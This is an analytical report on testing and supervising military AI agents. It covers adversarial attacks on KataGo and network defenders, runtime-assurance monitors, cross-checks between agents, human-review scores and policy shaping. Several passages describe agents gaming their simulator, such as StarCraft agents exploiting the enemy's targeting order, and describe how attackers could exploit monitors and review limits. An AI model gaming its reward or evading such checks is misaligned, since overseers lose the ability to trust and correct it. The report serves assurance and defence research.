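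The developer can search for weaknesses before an enemy does, and has better access than any enemy, including to the weights and the original simulator. But an attacker trained in the simulator may raise false alarms by exploiting the simulator's flaws, so testers have to reproduce each weakness outside it before they spend time on repairs. Missing a real weakness is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. This can happen because a simulated attacker can use only the actions that its designers included, while a real enemy can use decoys, jamming or a weapon that nobody modelled.

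Potteiger and colleagues came close to this kind of test when they retrained the KEEP defender to stop their new attacker. But KataGo also stopped losing to its first attacker after retraining, so it would be more informative to train another attacker against the retrained KEEP defender and measure how often it succeeds.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) provides similar evidence from software security. AI agents took turns attacking a program and repairing it, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one case a test confirmed that the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found another way in. The same agents continued from one round to the next, so the rounds were not independent trials. Real attackers also cannot always read a repair, and the targets were ordinary programs rather than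 trained agents. Even so, stopping a known attack was poor evidence that the defender had removed the weakness.

### What a failed search proves

A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, because testers can replay it and count how often it works, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the agent has none. The protected version of KataGo won all 1,000 games against the passing attacker, so by the earlier 3/n rule, its failure rate against that attacker was probably below 0.3%. But the next attacker won all 1,048 games against the same version playing without search.

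Tseng and colleagues saw a similar problem in their nine rounds. Three of the intermediate victims looked fairly robust because the attackers trained against them had poor win rates. But the final attacker beat every victim in the series, even when the victims searched heavily. The earlier attackers had apparently done poorly because they got stuck on inferior strategies.

Suppose p is the probability, before testing, that an agent has a serious weakness, and d is the probability that a search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the weakness exists is

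p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.5, a search that finds 70% of weaknesses lowers the probability to 23%. One that finds only 20% lowers it to 44%, so the testers have learned little. Nobody knows d for a new combat agent. Developers could estimate it by training agents with known weaknesses and counting how many the search finds, much as Dodge used damaged agents to test human reviewers. But weaknesses that people know how to plant may be easier to find than others, so the estimate would probably be too high.

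Adversarial testing can therefore support a limited certificate, for example that ten attackers with full access to this version of the agent, each trained for a specified time in a specified simulator, won no more than 2% of fights. An approving official can use this to compare the attackers' effort with what an enemy could manage. The certificate does not guarantee that the agent has no weaknesses, and it expires when engineers change the policy.

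Tseng and colleagues suggest three standards that could make such a certificate more precise. The agent should not make losing mistakes that a person would avoid, an attacker should need a lot of computation to beat it, and the agent should be able to overcome its weaknesses by thinking for longer. The first standard is hard to apply to a manoeuvre that no person could fly. The third is of little use to an agent that has to act ten times a second.

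### The cost of attack and defence

Training the passing attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The first ring attacker took 14%, or about 2,200 days on one V100, a graphics processor made for data centres. A hundred V100s could do this in about three weeks, which is well within the means of a state. Against the victim that had been through nine rounds of defence, the final attacker's training used 26% as much computing as the victim's, and the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits used less than 5%.

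These comparisons include the computing used to make KataGo strong in the first place. Once an attack is known, training the victim to resist it takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A developer has to find and repair every weakness. An enemy who can run a copy of the agent needs only one weakness that the developer missed, and finding it takes about as much computing as each of the developer's own searches.

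Defensive training still increases the computation an attack needs. Wang and colleagues had to train their attacker for another 1,155 processor-days to win 47% of games against the May 2023 version, and they think a lot more defensive training might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues recommend finding ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, so that a victim can learn from many more of them. They also suggest replacing self-play with training against a varied population of opponents, as Heron did with its league of 102 agents, though nobody has shown that this would have prevented the ring weakness.

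*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for a varied set of situations in which an agent performs badly. It works with any type of agent and takes fewer resources than training an attacker, so a test team could run it after each software update and train attackers only for major versions. But the search does not show whether an enemy could bring these situations about, and the most important finding from the attack on KataGo was that an opponent could.

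## Limits, cross-checks and rules for supervisors

KataGo kept losing to new attackers after nine rounds of adversarial training, so an armed force may have to use an agent before anyone has found all its weaknesses. People can still limit the harm without understanding the agent's tactics. They can block its dangerous commands, compare it with other agents, decide in advance when a person should step in, or train it to stay close to human practice.

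### Doctrine in training

Officers would find it easier to supervise an agent that followed doctrine, an armed force's written guidance on how to fight, because they would recognise its tactics. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) describes a first step towards such an agent. The team, from the German armed forces and Airbus, trained an agent to command up to ten companies in a simulated ground battle, where one side tries to take an area and the other to hold it.

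The operator picks an objective, such as attacking as quickly as possible or losing as few troops as possible, and the agent receives it as text. Late in training, the software selected objectives at random and changed the reward to match. The agent gives orders using a vocabulary of 22 words and symbols, including "attack", "observe" and "artillery". Scripts written by people with military knowledge carry out the orders.

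The same policy moved its companies differently under the two objectives, so an operator could change the agent's priorities without retraining it. But an objective is not doctrine, and Möbius and colleagues present their work as groundwork for agents that uphold doctrine later. They also say that the agent's decisions become easier to understand. From an order to attack a certain point, an officer can learn what a company will do next, but not why, and they report no test with officers of whether the decisions are easier to understand.

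The US Army Research Laboratory tested doctrine more directly. Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, trained eight simulated soldiers to fight eight others on a small StarCraft II map. The researchers used the doctrine for an envelopment, in which one group holds the enemy's attention from the front while another goes round to attack from the side. The light version only placed the soldiers in two separate groups at the start. In the heavy version, a script also moved both groups into position before the learned policy took over. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

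| Training | Battles won | Own soldiers lost, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 70% | 2.37 |
| Light doctrine | 91% | 2.12 |
| Heavy doctrine | 93% | 2.80 |
| Light doctrine, with the enemy alerted to both groups at once | 100% | 1.76 |

In three of the ten runs without doctrine, the agents learned to do almost nothing. They lost hardly any soldiers, which makes the average losses for RL alone misleadingly low, but they won at most 20% of their battles. In the best run without doctrine, the agents exploited the simulator. The enemy's software attacked soldiers in the order they had set off a sensor, and the agents partly learned to arrange themselves so that the enemy chased the ones at the back while the others shot at it.

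With light doctrine, the agents in most runs found an ambush instead of an envelopment. One group lured the enemy past an obstacle while the other attacked from the side. An officer would recognise this tactic even though nobody had programmed it, so a small amount of human structure may be enough to make an agent's behaviour familiar.

The evidence that doctrine improves reliability is thin. If doctrine made no difference, a gap as large as that between seven and ten successful runs would arise by chance about one time in five. In addition, the soldiers trained without doctrine all started in the same place, so the benefit may have come from the other soldiers' better starting positions. Adding more doctrine did not clearly help.

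### A penalty for departing from human play

Developers can also penalise an agent for acting differently from people. They first train a network to imitate human players, which gives a probability h(a) for each action a. The agent's policy π then maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / h(a))

The first sum is the expected value of the agent's choice. The second, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the agent behaves exactly like the human model and grows as the two differ. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule is

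π(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The agent starts from human habits and shifts towards the actions it values more highly.

Suppose a human would play an unusual move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37, and its value is 0.1 higher than that of an ordinary move that a human would play with a probability near 1. At λ = 0.01, the odds in favour of the unusual move are 0.0001 × e¹⁰, or about 2.2 to 1, so the agent plays it more often than the ordinary one. Doubling the penalty to λ = 0.02 cuts the odds to 0.0001 × e⁵, or about 0.015 to 1, so the agent almost never plays it.

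The penalty excludes good surprises as well as bad ones. Q is the agent's own estimate, so a brilliant move and an exploit of the simulator are treated the same if the agent expects an extra 0.1 from each. Reviewers can still use the formula to find surprises by listing the actions the agent chose that people would hardly ever choose. An action that people choose with probability h needs an advantage of roughly λ ln(1/h) to become the favourite over an ordinary move. At λ = 0.01, that is about 0.02 for an action people choose one time in ten and 0.09 for one they choose one time in 10,000.

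An agent that departs slightly from pure imitation can play more like a human. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a short search to networks that imitate chess and Go players, and varied how strongly the search favoured the network's moves. Their best chess network predicted 53.2% of human moves by itself and 54.3% when the search moderately favoured its moves. When the search favoured them less, accuracy fell to 52.4%. In Go, accuracy likewise rose from 57.8% to 58.5%, then fell to 57.1%.

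Some settings won more than 90% of games against the imitation network alone and also predicted human play better than it did, presumably because strong players look ahead too. But imitation networks are weaker than the experts they copy, so the comparison does not show how much strength a superhuman agent would lose if it had to stay close to human play.

Human habits can help an agent that has to cooperate with people. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory but need one another's help. DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the full game with players who behaved like people. Players can cooperate through many different conventions, and an agent that trains only with copies of itself may settle on ones that no person uses.

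In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept the penalty during self-play. They found that an agent that started from human games but then trained without the penalty still learned to play in ways that did not fit with how people play. They entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who could not send messages. Both versions scored higher on average than everyone else who played more than two games.

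An aircraft that flies beside human pilots has a similar need for shared habits. But records of human air combat are scarce, and they include habits formed for reasons that do not apply to an agent. A penalty for departing from human habits would discourage the missile-evasion agent's reversed bank, which is uncomfortable for pilots, even if it were the better escape for an uncrewed aircraft. An enemy who had studied the same doctrine would also find the agent easier to predict.

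### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance leaves the agent's policy alone and checks each command before the aircraft carries it out. Engineers define a set of safe states, S, and build a simple backup controller that can keep the aircraft inside S from any state in it. At each step, the monitor applies this rule:

- If the agent's action a would take the aircraft from its present state s to a state inside S, pass the action on.
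- Otherwise, use the backup controller's action, b(s).

If the aircraft starts inside S and the monitor predicts its motion correctly, the aircraft stays inside S whatever the agent does. Engineers therefore have to verify the monitor, the backup controller and the model of the aircraft, all of which can be much simpler than the agent's network.

Suppose the aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet and the backup controller pulls it out of any dive. If the speed stays constant, the height lost in the pull-out is

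(v² / a)(1 − cos θ)

where v is the speed, a is the acceleration that bends the flight path upwards and θ is the angle of the dive. At 800 feet per second, or about 474 knots, and an acceleration of four times gravity, the aircraft loses 666 feet from a 30-degree dive and 2,484 feet from a 60-degree dive. The monitor therefore has to take over at about 1,670 feet in the first case and 3,480 feet in the second. A simple altitude alarm at 1,000 feet would be too late in both. A gentler backup that pulls half as hard would need twice the height and leave the agent less room to manoeuvre.

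The best-known flight evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which overrides human pilots and has been used on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. This is strong evidence that a simple system can take over a fighter at the last moment, but weaker evidence about learned agents, which may fly into states that human pilots never reach.

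An enemy aircraft also moves, unlike terrain, so a monitor that guaranteed 500 feet of separation in a dogfight would have to allow for anything the opponent might do in the next few seconds. It would therefore intervene early and often. Such a limit would have stopped Heron's agent from coming within 100 feet of its opponent, without anyone needing to know why it flew so close, but it might also have removed much of the agent's advantage. An enemy who discovered a limit could also exploit it, for example by diving towards the minimum altitude and waiting for the agent to pull up.

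Runtime assurance limits physical danger but does not check whether the agent's tactics are sound. An agent can stay within every safety limit while it flies into an ambush or wastes all its missiles.

The safe set is harder to define for a network defender. A monitor could cap how often the defender uses Restore, which would have restrained the CAGE-trained defenders that used it in 86 of 100 steps. But the defender may have no safe backup action once it reaches the cap, because leaving an infected server running helps the attacker and disconnecting it stops people's work.

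### Agreement between agents

Hill and Blair propose checking AI systems against one another as an answer to the commander's dilemma. They take the idea from artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if independently calculated firing solutions match within a tolerance. Several agents, built separately and perhaps with different algorithms or training data, would analyse the same problem. If they agreed, the recommendation would go to the commander. If they disagreed, a person would look for the cause, such as a hidden bias or faulty data.

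The value of agreement between agents depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a plan will succeed, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The table compares fully independent errors with a case where half of each agent's errors come from one flaw all three share.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
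| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| All three are right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| The agents disagree | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 0.1% | 5.8% |

A unanimous answer is very unlikely to be wrong if the agents' errors are independent, but with the shared flaw it is still wrong 5.8% of the time, only a modest improvement on asking one agent. The shared flaw also makes the agents agree more often, so a commander who chose the group whose agents agreed more would pick the group with the shared flaw.

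Nobody appears to have measured how often separately built military agents fail together, but there are good reasons to expect that they will. Researchers often train agents in the same simulators, and several of the strongest CAGE 2 defenders relied on the same decoy, which had a bug. In AlphaDogfight, two companies separately arrived at similar head-on attacks under the same scoring rule. Players also used the ring tactic against KataGo and several other Go programs built by different teams.

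Some separate agents are not independent. All the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) share the same core software, so agreement between two different models may be no stronger evidence than the output of one. An armed force could test for shared flaws before relying on agreement. If two agents each fail 100 of 1,000 test scenarios and their failures are independent, they should both fail about ten of the same scenarios. With the shared flaw in the table, that number would be about 53. This test works only where somebody knows the right answer, and it will miss a flaw that the scenarios share with the agents.

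The artillery comparison also has limits. A firing solution has a correct answer, and an observer can see where the shell lands. A campaign, however, may have several good plans, so agents that propose different ones are not necessarily wrong. Nobody can see how a plan performs until the fighting starts. Asking every agent to assess the same plan would make their answers easier to compare.

Even then, requiring agents to agree favours plans that most of them already recognise as good. If one agent found the equivalent of move 37 and the other two rated it poorly, the system would pass the disagreement to a person, who would have to judge a plan they did not understand while two agents advised against it. Cross-checks are therefore better at catching an agent's errors than at approving its discoveries.

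### A manual for supervising agents

*Search* recommends that the US Air Force write a manual for people who command agents, covering every aircraft that uses them. The service already has similar manuals for flight testing and for evacuating patients by air. The paper argues that only telling operators to expect surprises would be too vague, and that Directive 3000.09 is the wrong place for detailed rules.

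The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a person. A pilot who had spent 20 years supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to fly bombing missions in a B-2. An agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt easily to a strike mission but do worse at its original job if the area changed shape. Search would therefore classify risk by tasks such as staying inside a boundary or timing the release of a weapon. Combat aircrew would make the final decision on the categories.

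The manual would express these risks as probabilities, which operators need when deciding whether to override a surprising action. According to Search, these probabilities will not be easy to calculate. They would come largely from simulators, and someone has to guess which features of a task affect the agent's behaviour. The shape of the patrol area is an obvious candidate now that Search has identified it, but an opaque agent may depend on something that no one has thought to record.

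The rating would also rise when the operator has little attention to spare, because the same error rate then carries more risk. The pilot in Search's example, who can send only one command every five minutes, would correct a fault after an average of two and a half minutes. At 400 knots, the agent would have flown almost 17 nautical miles by then. An operator who could send one every ten seconds would correct the same fault after about half a nautical mile.

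This problem is becoming practical. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) in flight, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). Past proposals have ranged from three to eight CCAs for each crewed fighter, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). A pilot who could command one aircraft every five minutes would reach each aircraft in a group of eight once every 40 minutes.

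On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition official, told a conference that mental workload was already overwhelming operators. Trevithick reports that Cropsey wants combat decisions to become "largely intuitive". Simpler displays would help a busy pilot, but operators could still override good tactics that they do not understand. Displays that also included Search's map of the agent's reliability at each task would help more.

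### Scores that trigger human review

A network defender may face far more decisions than a person can check, so some researchers have software choose which ones to pass on. In April 2026, *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposed a system with two policies. One earns rewards mainly for stopping threats, and the other for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. The software calculates how far apart their choices are, and also gives each decision a score between 0 and 1:

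score = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

Clarity is higher when a few inputs explain the decision and small changes in the data do not alter it. Completeness is higher when training included many similar situations. Confidence is higher when the chosen action is rated well above the alternatives and the two policies agree. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. If the score is too low or the policies differ too much, the system stops and requests input from a person.

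On a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, the system wrongly treated 1.8% of harmless records as attacks, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. Without the cautious policy, the system's false-alarm rate rose to 21.2%, which is good evidence that the policy reduced false alarms on this dataset.

The results are less impressive for a working network. The published error rates imply that about 85% of the test records were attacks, whereas most events on a real network are harmless. If one event in 1,000 were an attack, about 95% of the system's alarms would be false at the same error rates. The dataset also came from a laboratory, and no analysts took part in the test.

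The test also does not show that the score sends the right decisions to people. High scores went with agreement between the policies, but this is partly because agreement is used to calculate the score. The two policies also have the same network design and receive the same inputs, and the paper warns that they may share blind spots. KataGo was more than 99% confident while it was losing its rings. A defender with a similar flaw could get a high score for confidence when it most needed a supervisor.

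To prevent fatigue, the paper suggests limiting how many cases each analyst receives in a given period and delaying the less risky ones. This is sensible because people who receive constant alarms stop reading them carefully. But an attacker who knew about the limit could use it up by creating many ambiguous events, then hope that the real attack was among the delayed cases.

### Adjusting a trained defender

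Supervisors may also want to change an agent's priorities during an attack, when there is no time to retrain it. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested a method called policy shaping. It mixes the trained policy with a second policy that favours an objective the operator has chosen:

π(a) = (1 − α) × π_trained(a) + α × π_objective(a)

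With α = 0 the trained policy has full control, and with α = 1 the second policy does. In the adaptive version, α is normally 0 and switches to 1 when the defender detects an attack on a machine that matters to the objective. An operator can easily understand this rule, but it doesn't make the trained policy any less opaque.

The researchers added three important servers to CAGE 2 but left them out of the trained agent's reward, so the agent ignored them. The table shows the results when an attacker wandered through the network looking for these servers and the operator's objective was to keep all three available. The damage score measures harm to the servers, so lower is better. The best possible reward is zero.

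| Defender | Reward, 16 machines | Damage, 16 machines | Reward, 46 machines | Damage, 46 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors the network | −3,199 | 0.61 | −8,343 | 0.56 |
| Trained agent, unchanged | −588 | 0.61 | −2,102 | 0.59 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | −1,947 | 0.15 | −11,627 | 0.14 |
| Second policy alone (α = 1) | −5,492 | 0.09 | −29,726 | 0.08 |
| Adaptive switching | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 | 0.08 |
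| Retrained with a bonus for the objective | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,974 | 0.48 |

Retraining worked best on the small network but mostly failed on the larger one, perhaps because the agent had too many states and actions to learn the extra objective. Policy shaping protected the servers on both networks, which is an advantage when priorities change faster than engineers can retrain an agent.

Doing so left the rest of the network much worse off. On 46 machines, the adaptive defender earned a lower reward than one that only watched. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that the method preserves core defence performance, but this depends on the attacker. On the small network, the adaptive defender scored −724 against an attacker that ignored the three servers, about the same as the unchanged agent's −729. Against an attacker that targeted the servers directly, it scored −375, compared with −296 for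 the unchanged agent.

The researchers also report an alignment score, the share of steps in which the defender chose an action that served the objective. The score was 1.00 when the second policy had full control and about 0.5 for the equal mix. It mainly reflects how often the second policy was in control, so the damage score is the better measure of success.

Adaptive switching also reacts late. If the attacker compromises a server at one step, the defender detects it only at the next, and until then the trained policy gives the server no special protection. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching at early signs of an attack. That would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, and on the larger network every unnecessary switch could leave other machines exposed.
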